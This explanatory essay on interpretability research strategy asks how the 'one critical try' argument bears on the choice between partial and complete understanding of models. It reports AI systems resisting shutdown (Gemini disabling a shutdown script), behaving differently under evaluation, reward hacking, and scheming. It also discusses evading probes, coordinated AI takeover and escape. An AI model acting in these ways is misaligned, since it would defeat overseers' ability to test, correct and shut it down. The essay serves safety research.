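# Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability when AI mistakes are assumed to be recoverable

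## What pragmatic and ambitious interpretability are

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained AI model holds at each step of its work and how those steps lead to its output. Some researchers pursue it out of curiosity, but many others work on AI safety and want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. For several years, leading teams aimed to understand models completely. One argument for this aim, known as "one critical try", was that the first operation of an AI able to disempower humanity must go right, because failure would leave no chance to try again. Between 2024 and 2026, several of these teams turned to partial tools, which read or change some aspect of a model without explaining the whole. Whether that was a sound choice depends in part on whether people can survive, trace and correct the mistakes AI systems make.

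### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. In a language model, text is converted into numbers, which each layer multiplies and adds using stored values called weights. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer's results determine the next word. Programmers don't write the weights. A training procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast number of examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that developers therefore specify how a model learns and not what it learns. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes language models as "grown, not built". Developers can produce a capable system without understanding its internal mechanisms, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,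 2025) observes that in almost all cases they don't understand them.

It is hard to say what the numbers in a neural network mean, even though anyone who holds the weights can look at all of them. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers first looked for single units, called neurons, that each matched one concept, but found that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Researchers now look mostly for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept or property. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation, such as choosing which of two names should complete a sentence.

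### A worked example

Suppose a toy network has an activation of three numbers, (a, b, c), halfway through processing a message. Its owners notice it answers some messages guardedly and others freely, and they suspect it detects when it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can invalidate a safety test. The owners run many test messages and many ordinary ones through the network and average the activations for each group. The average is (3, 1, 2) for test messages and (1, 1, 0) for ordinary ones.

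A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, and the simplest kind is a weighted sum. Here the weights might be 1, 0 and 1, with a cut-off of 3:

score = 1·a + 0·b + 1·c − 3

A positive score means "test". The number b has a weight of zero because it did not differ between the two groups. A new message with activation (4, 1, 2) scores 3, so the probe marks it as a test.

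A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change what the model does. One common method is to take the difference between the two averages, (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2). The owners subtract this vector from the new message's activation, which leaves (2, 1, 0), and then run the rest of the network. The probe's score drops to −1, and the reply is no longer guarded.

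The owners can now detect the property and change the behaviour, and they still do not know how the network gets from three numbers to a reply. Since the example is invented, the answer is available. The next layer computes two things:

guardedness = max(0, c − 1)

sabotage = max(0, b − 5)

When guardedness is above zero, the reply is guarded, and when sabotage is above zero, the network puts a flaw into any code it writes.

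| Message | Activation | Probe score | Guardedness | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New message | (4, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Same message after steering | (2, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary message, neatly formatted | (5, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare message | (1, 9, 0) | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Only c produces the guarded replies. Neither rule uses the number a, which happens to track the neat formatting that test messages usually have. A neatly formatted ordinary message therefore sets off a false alarm, and half of the steering vector had no effect. More seriously, the probe and the steering vector miss the sabotage rule, because both were built from the owners' sample and no message in it had a value of b above 5. A complete account would contain both rules and the earlier steps that turn words into a, b and c. Someone could use it to work out which messages push b above 5, or to show that none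 can.

Real probes have the same weakness. High accuracy shows that the activations contain some information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from image models. The layer just before the one that detects dog heads has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head very well, so a probe will find a "dog detector" in that layer even though the layer does not have one yet.

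Probes also require somebody to name the property in advance, which sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rewritten activations, plus a penalty on the total amount of features used, which pushes most of those amounts to zero. In the toy case, it might rewrite (4, 1, 2) as 2 × (1, 0, 1) plus 2 × (1, 0, 0), which gives (4, 0, 2). The missing 1 is the approximation error, and here it falls on b, the number that controls sabotage. Researchers would then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, perhaps calling these two "test" and "neat formatting".

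Auditing combines such tools to find hidden goals or unwanted behaviour in a model, before or after release. To practise, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and check whether auditors can find it.

### Ambitious interpretability

In 2023, Olah described what researchers at the AI company Anthropic ultimately hoped to achieve. For safety, they wanted to be able to justify claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals with average performance over a known range of inputs, but "never" also covers unfamiliar inputs and worst cases. Olah's tentative answer was a complete set of the model's features, which a researcher could check one by one to have some way of reasoning about everything the model might do. Circuits would make the checking rigorous, because claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical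 reasoning. Olah did not expect people to work at that level all the time. Programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but they can reduce a program to them when they need to settle a doubt. Olah called the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, stated the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work". Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compared partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's actual state, and programmers who open one often discover that several of their assumptions were false. Gao's other reason for seeking full understanding was durability, since people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes to a model would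 break it.

Gao concedes that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding" and proposes to measure progress toward it instead. Sharkey and colleagues describe the route as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the hypotheses. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. Either is enough to meet this definition. Prediction on arbitrary inputs is close to what Olah and Gao want, but a researcher can accomplish a practical goal with far less understanding. From here on, "ambitious interpretability" means research that aims at a complete, tested account of how a network computes its outputs.

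Anthropic's interpretability team pursued that aim for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that its priorities have since shifted substantially.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering, partly because the results were disappointing. The team said it would now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and judge its work by results on measurable tasks.

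The method starts from a distant goal and works back to something a researcher can try this month. In the toy example, the goal is to assess how safe future models are. A useful stepping stone, which the team calls a North Star, is to stop models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher picks a proxy task, such as finding a current model that behaves differently because it recognises tests and suppressing that behaviour. The team judges a proxy task by whether success would persuade you that you had come closer to the North Star. It warns that proxies can fail. For instance, a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

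Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. The team's examples include an auditing exercise in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour is another such task.

The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism. Researchers should first try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more elaborate only when these have failed. The team says it would still welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked.

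To show how much this broadens the field, Google DeepMind divides methods by whether they use a model's internals (white-box) or not (black-box), and by whether they aim at understanding or at something else. The table uses the team's names.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other ends |
|---|---|---|
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Model internals, such as steering a model or monitoring it for misuse with probes |
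| Black-box methods | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning, such as training on better data |

The team used to confine itself to mechanistic interpretability, but its scope now covers every cell except standard machine learning. An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gives an example of a black-box explanation. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that two of its instructions conflicted, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence. The model then complied every time, and the researchers did not need to examine its activations.

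### Coverage, measurement and timing

Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability differ over how much of a model to explain, how to measure progress, and when the work should become useful. A researcher can agree with the pragmatic programme on one of these questions and the ambitious programme on another, though people often describe the two as a single choice between depth and usefulness.

Google DeepMind suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to study the legible part and ignore the rest or put bounds on it. Someone who wants to say that a model will never lie cannot study only the legible part, because the rule that matters may be in the tail, as the sabotage rule was.

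The argument about measurement is mostly about approximation error. Sparse autoencoders' approximation error fell during 2024, but the Google DeepMind team could not tell how much this mattered, or how small the error would have to be for the tool to be useful. The team therefore wants researchers to show the value of all interpretability work, including ambitious work, on tasks. Gao prefers to test the explanation itself, by checking whether the model still performs when researchers replace the parts being explained with the explanation. The toy steering vector would fail this test, even though it would pass one based on tasks.

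The timescales of pragmatic and ambitious interpretability can overlap. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic work as short-term and ambitious work as long-term. Lindsey does describe a short horizon for Anthropic's team, which now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But Google DeepMind, which also takes a pragmatic approach, wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. One supporter of ambitious research, replying to Gao, suggested a similar timescale, proposing to call an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

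The belief that mistakes are recoverable is most directly relevant to how much of a model people need to understand. If they expect to notice and correct failures, they can accept gaps in what they know about it. It is much less obvious that this belief should determine how they evaluate research or how long they are willing to wait for results.

### Hard cases

Suppose a safety team traces a circuit that accounts for part of an unwanted behaviour, disables the circuit, and sees the behaviour disappear in every test. This is a pragmatic success, even though the team used the classic tools of mechanistic interpretability. An ambitious researcher would consider the work unfinished. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can find one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and those others may produce it on untested inputs.

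Gao's own recent work is also partial. The group trains new models with sparse internal connections and explains simple behaviours with circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, which leaves most of each model unexplained. The work still belongs to the ambitious programme because the group scores each circuit by how faithfully it accounts for the behaviour and treats the circuit as a step toward a fully interpretable small model. Barez and colleagues think building models to be interpretable blurs the boundary between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, since it pursues the ambitious goal through a practical change in design.

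A steering vector can work even when nobody knows why. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, in large part because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind cites this as a model of pragmatic work and, in the same document, classes it as "model internals but not interpretability". The label is fair, but the vector might also have carried some concept of misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused part of the 8 per cent. The team doubts that this happened but says that researchers must check for it. Checking means learning something about what the vector represents, so even a pragmatic result can need more explanation than the method that produced it provides.

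A commenter questioned Gao about what "full understanding" means in the definition of ambitious interpretability. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. If it means that a person can answer any one question given enough time, they must still show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again requires all the detail. If it means only that the answers are more reliable than the ones partial tools give, the commenter saw no reason to keep calling the work ambitious. The objection is strong against anyone who promises certainty but weaker against a definition based on aim, since researchers can work toward a complete account, and treat whatever they have not explained as a shortcoming, without expecting to finish.

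## What "one critical try" means and what changes without it

How well people need to understand an AI depends on what happens if they are wrong about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of the view that humanity would not survive its first serious error.

### The premise

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of which is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A try is critical when the AI is capable enough that running it unaligned would kill everyone. Such an AI might, for example, be able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

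Yudkowsky agreed that developers can first gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but what they learn has to carry over to stronger ones. Developers train a model by running it, grading its outputs and adjusting it, which they can't do if an output kills the graders. So they have to train the model at a safe level of capability, and it has to keep behaving well when its capability reaches a dangerous level.

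Yudkowsky gave several reasons to doubt that it would. An AI that reasons well won't try to overthrow its developers until it expects to succeed, so nobody can watch it face that choice while it is weak. Deception also takes some ability, and Yudkowsky reasoned that if it emerges about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of them will appear only after AIs have begun to hide things. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce each in the right form, and find fixes that still worked on a much more capable system.

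Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people could solve it in a hundred years with unlimited retries. He would have accepted an AI that could carry out some pivotal feat of engineering if it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The essay compares testing a weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A thief might repay the ten dollars because he can tell that only the billion is worth stealing.

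### Three analogies and the objections to them

In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, NASA engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another instruction. The engineers had planned to fix mistakes by sending corrections, but this mistake left the lander unable to receive them. Similarly, developers can correct an AI by retraining it or shutting it down, but only while the AI is unable to interfere.

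Some readers of Yudkowsky's post wondered why nobody had caught the error by testing the update on a replica. One reply was that the engineers were short of time, because the battery would never recover if it fully drained. Another reader distinguished errors like this one, which more care could have prevented, from problems that show up only in the real attempt. The distinction is sound. Viking shows how fragile a repair channel can be, but engineers could have found this fault on Earth.

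Mars Observer comes closer to that. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, eleven months into its flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky pointed out that the engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly, whereas nobody knows nearly as much about what happens inside an AI.

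Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, added that until about 2009, roughly half of cubesats, which are very small satellites, never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20 per cent, partly, Wagner thought, because newcomers could buy parts that had already flown from suppliers who had learned from earlier failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thought AI would be harder to rehearse than spaceflight because an AI, unlike a rocket, might work out whether it is in a test and behave accordingly.

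The last analogy is the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that France began building in 1929. Planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they expected to slow an army long enough for France to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than they expected, and France fell. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that gradual progress doesn't guarantee many tries. German battalions crossed the border one after another and French soldiers fought many engagements, but France had no time to rebuild its defences in between, so the engagements amounted to a single try.

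One commenter, relying on military historians, replied that France built the Maginot Line to push the fighting into Belgium, and that this worked but the French army then lost the battle there. This objection affects the historical account more than the argument. A more damaging objection was that Germany also had one try, and won. If each side in a war gets a single try and one of them often succeeds, then having a single try can't by itself make success unlikely. The commenter who raised this mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about AI, but attributed the danger to the gap between safe tests and the real case, and to the difficulty of the task.

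Yudkowsky picked these cases because they failed, so they show how single-try projects go wrong, not how often. Another reader suggested comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast people can correct it. Viking's operators lost all ability to correct it, Mars Observer's operators never saw the drift, and France misjudged both speeds. This comparison is a useful way to think about recoverable mistakes, meaning failures that people survive, notice, trace to a cause and correct before irreversible harm occurs. A failure is recoverable only if people have time for all of these steps.

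### When a try becomes critical

Joe Carlsmith made the idea more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). Sipping from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, because if the water were poisoned you would not live to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. An unrecoverable failure is alarming only when it is also reasonably probable. People have also got difficult things right the first time, including the moon landing, by practising in conditions that were safer but similar enough. Carlsmith takes the core worry to be that AI developers can't practise this way.

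On Carlsmith's account, the critical try comes when AIs first have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one or several of them could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people are relying on AIs not to choose to take over, whereas before they were safe because AIs couldn't. Developers won't necessarily know when they have reached this point, and they may face more critical tries as they build stronger systems.

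Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind | What the AIs could do | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | People could avoid it by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and has the means to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need AIs to restrain other AIs |
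| Short-term correlation | Several AIs, each seeking power separately within a short period, would disempower humanity | Harder still, because blocking coordination does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Coordination is a problem because defending against one superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and the more people rely on such defenders, the more power AIs hold as a group. Carlsmith suggests remedies including defensive tools that are not agents, technology whose properties people can check for themselves, and limits on how AIs communicate. These may not work on highly capable systems that interact in ways people can't follow.

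AIs' attempts can be correlated even if the AIs don't conspire. A war or natural disaster could make the same moment attractive to many AIs, or one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in. But if two AIs escape from their developers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going.

A reader of *Irretrievability* objected that extinction is always irreversible, so calling AI a one-try problem adds nothing. Someone else replied that an attempt is critical when it is likely to prevent further attempts. With enough warning of an asteroid, people could launch a mission, watch it fail and launch another, so they face a deadline rather than a critical try. An unaligned superintelligence, by contrast, could stop anyone from building a better one.

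Kokotajlo calls a try critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and treats being a "first" as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the try differs in important ways from earlier ones. Kokotajlo also expects several such tries, because each generation of AIs will help to build the next. If two tries each had a one-in-three chance of failure, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

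1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

Kokotajlo puts the overall chance of failure under companies' current plans at 80 or 90 per cent, mainly because they are racing each other. The one-in-three figure is a rough guess, but the breakdown suggests two separate remedies. Realistic tests that the model can't recognise as tests make the real case less new. Monitoring and several layers of safeguards make a failure less likely to be catastrophic.

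### The dispute over how much carries over

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, thought the phrase "first critical try" played down the value of trial and error, because AIs might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

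In 2026 Yudkowsky complained that people kept misreading the argument as a demand to learn nothing from earlier AIs and work everything out from theory. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, quoted Christiano, Marks and others as examples. A commenter who took Habryka's side compared such replies to telling a painter that he is neglecting the importance of sales when he has asked whether this month's sales will be enough to cover the rent.

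Others thought this was unfair. One reread the 2022 text and found that it allows for gathering information from weaker systems but is extremely negative about its value. On that reading, which seems right, Christiano exaggerated slightly and Marks summarised Yudkowsky accurately. *AGI Ruin* gives readers little reason to think people can learn enough from weaker systems, though Yudkowsky never wrote that they can learn nothing.

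Marks then restated the view without the disputed phrase. At each level of capability there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and it depends substantially on how people prepare using weaker AIs. They can study alignment on those AIs, strengthen the world's defences, and get the AIs to do useful safety research. This continues for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people have AIs that can safely handle the rest. Marks and another commenter both said the remaining disagreement is about how much that preparation helps, which is a quantitative question, and that *Irretrievability* does nothing to settle it. Neither the analogies nor the critics' general confidence in experiment provides an estimate.

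People who reject or soften the premise usually deny that a critical point will come, expect earlier failures to provide enough lessons before it does, or expect that most alignment failures won't be attempts to seize power. Each view implies that a different set of mistakes is recoverable.

### If no critical point comes

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over, and considers this plausible. Preventing every kind of decisive advantage is much harder. If AI development does not slow, Carlsmith expects some group of AIs to have a coordination advantage eventually. So anyone who denies that a critical point will come has to explain what would stop AIs from acting together, or from seeking power separately at about the same time.

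Suppose every attempt at takeover would fail because the world around the AI is strong enough to stop it, whether or not people understood the model. Some mistakes would still be unrecoverable. As one commenter pointed out, an AI could release an engineered virus, kill most people and then fail to establish itself. People also might not learn the right lesson from attempts that did little harm. Another commenter imagined a series of clumsy escapes that companies treat as security problems. The companies fix the security and the escapes stop for a while, but nobody corrects the goals that led to them.

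### If earlier failures teach enough

Here the critical point still comes, but people reach it prepared. They can recover from earlier mistakes, but a serious mistake at the critical point is as final as Yudkowsky says.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a detailed plan of this kind for early AGI systems, which are about as capable as human experts. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many different methods. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again. They also monitor the model after release to catch problems they missed. Anthropic hypothesizes that this process will probably produce a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

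The second half of that hypothesis is the harder one to establish. Suppose each attempt has a chance m of producing a misaligned model, the audits miss such a model with chance q, and they never raise a false alarm. Developers keep trying until a model passes. The chance that the one they end up with is misaligned is

mq / (mq + 1 − m).

If the audits miss one bad model in ten and a fifth of attempts go wrong, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being bad. If nine-tenths of attempts go wrong, that chance rises to 47 per cent, so passing the audits is much weaker evidence if alignment is hard. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate depends on people's prior beliefs, and that repeated rounds of retraining can select for models that evade the audits, which would raise q. It thinks developers might run thousands of rounds without much harm if they have a large and varied set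 of excellent audits, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three audits.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is some evidence for the plan, though the report could not include cases that nobody detected. Anthropic expects both of its main assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman. By then it hopes to have well-aligned AIs of roughly human ability doing much of the safety research, but Yudkowsky's premise would still apply to what those AIs build.

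Developers can also learn more from earlier failures if capabilities rise slowly, because they get more failures to study, from systems closer to the dangerous ones. Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In a discussion of Christiano's forecasting record in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a commenter reported that Christiano had said in conversation that this was now only 40 per cent likely. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff.

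### If most failures are not attempts to seize power

A model can be misaligned without aiming to take over. It might exploit a flaw in how developers score its work (reward hacking) or apply what it learned in the wrong situation. One reader of *Irretrievability* argued that only a scheming AI, one that hides its aims while seeking power, makes alignment a one-try problem. On this view, the most important number is the probability that a model is scheming if alignment has failed.

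Ordinary misbehaviour is easier to recover from because the model isn't trying to hide it. People can see the bad code or the false answer, look for the cause and retrain. During the development of Claude 3.7, for instance, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in coding tasks and partly reduced it by adjusting the training.

But the total risk can be high even if only a small share of failures involve scheming. If one failure in twenty involves scheming and developers have a hundred failures, they should expect about five to involve scheming. Experience with the other ninety-five may not help much, since a method that finds careless errors has not been tested on hidden ones. Failures that look harmless can also do damage indirectly. An AI that does sloppy safety research and persuades people that the research is good could leave them badly prepared for a later system that schemes.

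### From one try to complete understanding

Someone who accepts the premise that failure will at some point be final might conclude that developers need a complete account of an AI's internals. They might reason that tests of behaviour can't rule out such a failure in advance, because an AI could act well in tests and differently afterwards, and that a partial account could miss the one mechanism that matters.

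The case for examining an AI's internals is strong. Kokotajlo imagines spacecraft software with a variable that is always 1 in tests and becomes 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Many other calculations depend on the variable, and nobody can read the code. No number of successful tests would show what the software does when the variable is 0, but reading the code might.

It is less clear whether people need to read all of it. One commenter suggested that understanding a single component better, such as the valve on Mars Observer, could have saved each of the failed projects Yudkowsky cites. But engineers did not know beforehand which component that would be. The best argument for completeness is that people who don't know where a fault lies can't be sure that a partial inspection covers it. The owners of the toy network were in this position, since they had no reason to look at the number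 that controlled sabotage.

Even so, people do not need certainty when a failure would be final. Carlsmith's drinker does not analyse the water, and Yudkowsky would have settled for odds that most engineers would find appalling. How much people need to know about the model depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and on what other protections they have. Someone with realistic tests and strong outside safeguards could accept more gaps in that knowledge than someone relying on inspection alone.

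Even with an accurate account of every computation in a model, researchers might be unable to foresee what its plans would do in the world. Yudkowsky compared people facing a superintelligence's plans to someone in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could follow every part of the drawing and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know.

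In 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope of getting even that far. He argued that researchers had no idea what was going on inside large models, and that they could not tell from visualizations of a model's attention whether it was planning to kill anyone. Even if they discovered such a plan in a moderately capable AI, they would not know from that how to build a stronger one without it. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* discusses the same problem. It describes interpretability as work on carrying alignment over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, and asks what would deal with having only one try.

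Yudkowsky also warned against training a model on the verdicts of a detector of bad thoughts, because such training partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In the toy network, the probe adds a and c and ignores b. If the owners train the network to keep the probe's score low, it could stop registering that a message is a test, which is what they want. Or it could start carrying that information in b and computing its guarded replies from there. The score would fall in both cases, but in the second the behaviour would not change. A complete account of the retrained network would reveal this use of b, provided the owners had not trained against that account as well.

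Yudkowsky instead concluded from the premise of one critical try that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, because good engineers turn down projects that are far beyond their understanding. A person can therefore accept the premise and still think that its main implication is not a need for more interpretability, complete or partial.

### Inspection as a second chance

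Olah was more optimistic about what inspection could do. Evan Hubinger described his view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah, then at OpenAI, commented on the post that the description was pretty accurate. In this view, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. Developers examine what an AI has learned before releasing it. If they find something dangerous, they discard the AI and train another.

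Inspecting a model before release makes more mistakes recoverable because developers find them earlier, even if a failure after release could be final. For a sufficiently capable AI, an audit just before public release could be too late, because a company that uses a new model for its own research is already operating it.

Olah's team practised with an auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed by examining the network's internals, without looking at its errors. The aim was to find faults reliably. An auditor can find one alteration without explaining the whole network, but finding faults reliably gets harder as the range of possible faults grows.

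Olah did believe that a complete account was possible, one that might be as long as the Linux kernel's code but that people could understand and that would be faithful to the network. His colleague Gabriel Goh proposed testing faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs, by substituting the explanation for the network and checking that accuracy does not suffer. Gao later used a similar test. The test has a weakness as a safety standard, since an explanation of the toy network that left out the sabotage rule would pass on any set of messages where b never rises above 5.

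Hubinger's second chance depends on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the case Yudkowsky fears most. Olah thought that as models scaled up, their concepts would become clearer to people until the models reached roughly human ability, and then increasingly alien. If so, inspection would get harder at about the stage when a failure might become irrecoverable. Hubinger thought that AI assistance for the human inspectors might offset this. Rohin Shah, commenting on the same post, argued that understanding how a system works generally helps people build one that does what they want, but thought this argument would be a poor guide if capabilities jumped suddenly.

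Developers also have to act on what they find. In the 2026 discussion, one participant placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability because it could turn a critical failure into "just a regular failure". Another replied that the company would carry on anyway because it feared a competitor would catch up. *AGI Ruin* had made the same objection four years earlier, arguing that if one developer refuses to run a dangerous model, another may build its equivalent within a couple of years.

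## Why several teams narrowed their goals between 2024 and 2026

Olah's hope of catching a dangerous model before release depended on tools that could explain most of what a network does. By late 2023, some safety researchers doubted that anyone was close to having them. Over the next three years, interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic stopped treating complete understanding as their main aim.

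### Early doubts

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is an online debate held soon after Anthropic published an influential paper on sparse autoencoders in October 2023. The participants agreed that reverse engineering was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, but disagreed about how much of a model researchers would have to explain before it became useful.

They used a substitution test like Goh's on one component at a time. An explanation scored 100 per cent if the model still predicted text as well as before, and zero if the model did no better than when the component always gave its average output. Induction heads, among the best-known components, continue repeated sequences, so if "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, they predict "B". The participants guessed that a program following this rule exactly would score 10 to 20 per cent. The best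 example anyone offered was a component of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that stops the model from copying certain words. The explanation of this component scored 77 per cent, but only 30 to 40 per cent when researchers made it more specific.

One sceptic thought that even 90 per cent would be too low. Much of a language model's score comes from easy tasks such as basic grammar, which small, old models also get right. By the sceptic's rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98 per cent would perform no better than GPT-3.5 if it replaced the model. Researchers could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-4's performance and still miss whatever made it more capable than GPT-3.5, which is where a new danger would probably be.

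A defender of the field replied that a low overall score might not matter, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly everywhere. Some of the shortfall might also come from crude replacements that disturbed the rest of the network. But the defender thought a score of 99 per cent was probably unachievable, and was pessimistic about ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features, which might require 99.9 per cent.

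The sceptic wanted researchers either to show that their work was becoming more useful for some task or to give a clear argument that it would eventually be useful. Google DeepMind's team later adopted a similar standard, after spending much of 2024 on a method that did not meet it.

### A year of sparse autoencoders

In its first progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. The team hoped to put any activation into a readable form, which would have made many other interpretability problems easier. Some researchers hoped for a complete dictionary of features that they could search for dangerous ones, much as Olah had proposed.

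Researchers had no list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they measured how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals for a given number of active features. New designs kept improving this score, but Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, said in his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

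A perfect score would have been very informative, but an imperfect one is hard to interpret because it measures how much information is missing without identifying which information. In the toy network, b is 1 in nearly every message and causes sabotage only when it rises above 5. Suppose autoencoder X always loses b, and autoencoder Y always understates a by 1. Each has a squared error of 1 on an ordinary message. On the rare message (1, 9, 0), X's error is 81 and Y's is still 1. But if only one message in 100,000 is like this, X's average error is only 0.0008 higher than Y's. The scores are almost identical, even though X loses the number that controls sabotage and Y's error doesn't affect the output.

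### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model agrees to help. They had reason to expect the method to do well. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to do this, so it should work better on unfamiliar data.

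They trained the probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as it processed 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Other prompts looked harmful but asked only for something innocent, such as a count of the words in a harmful request. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from different collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

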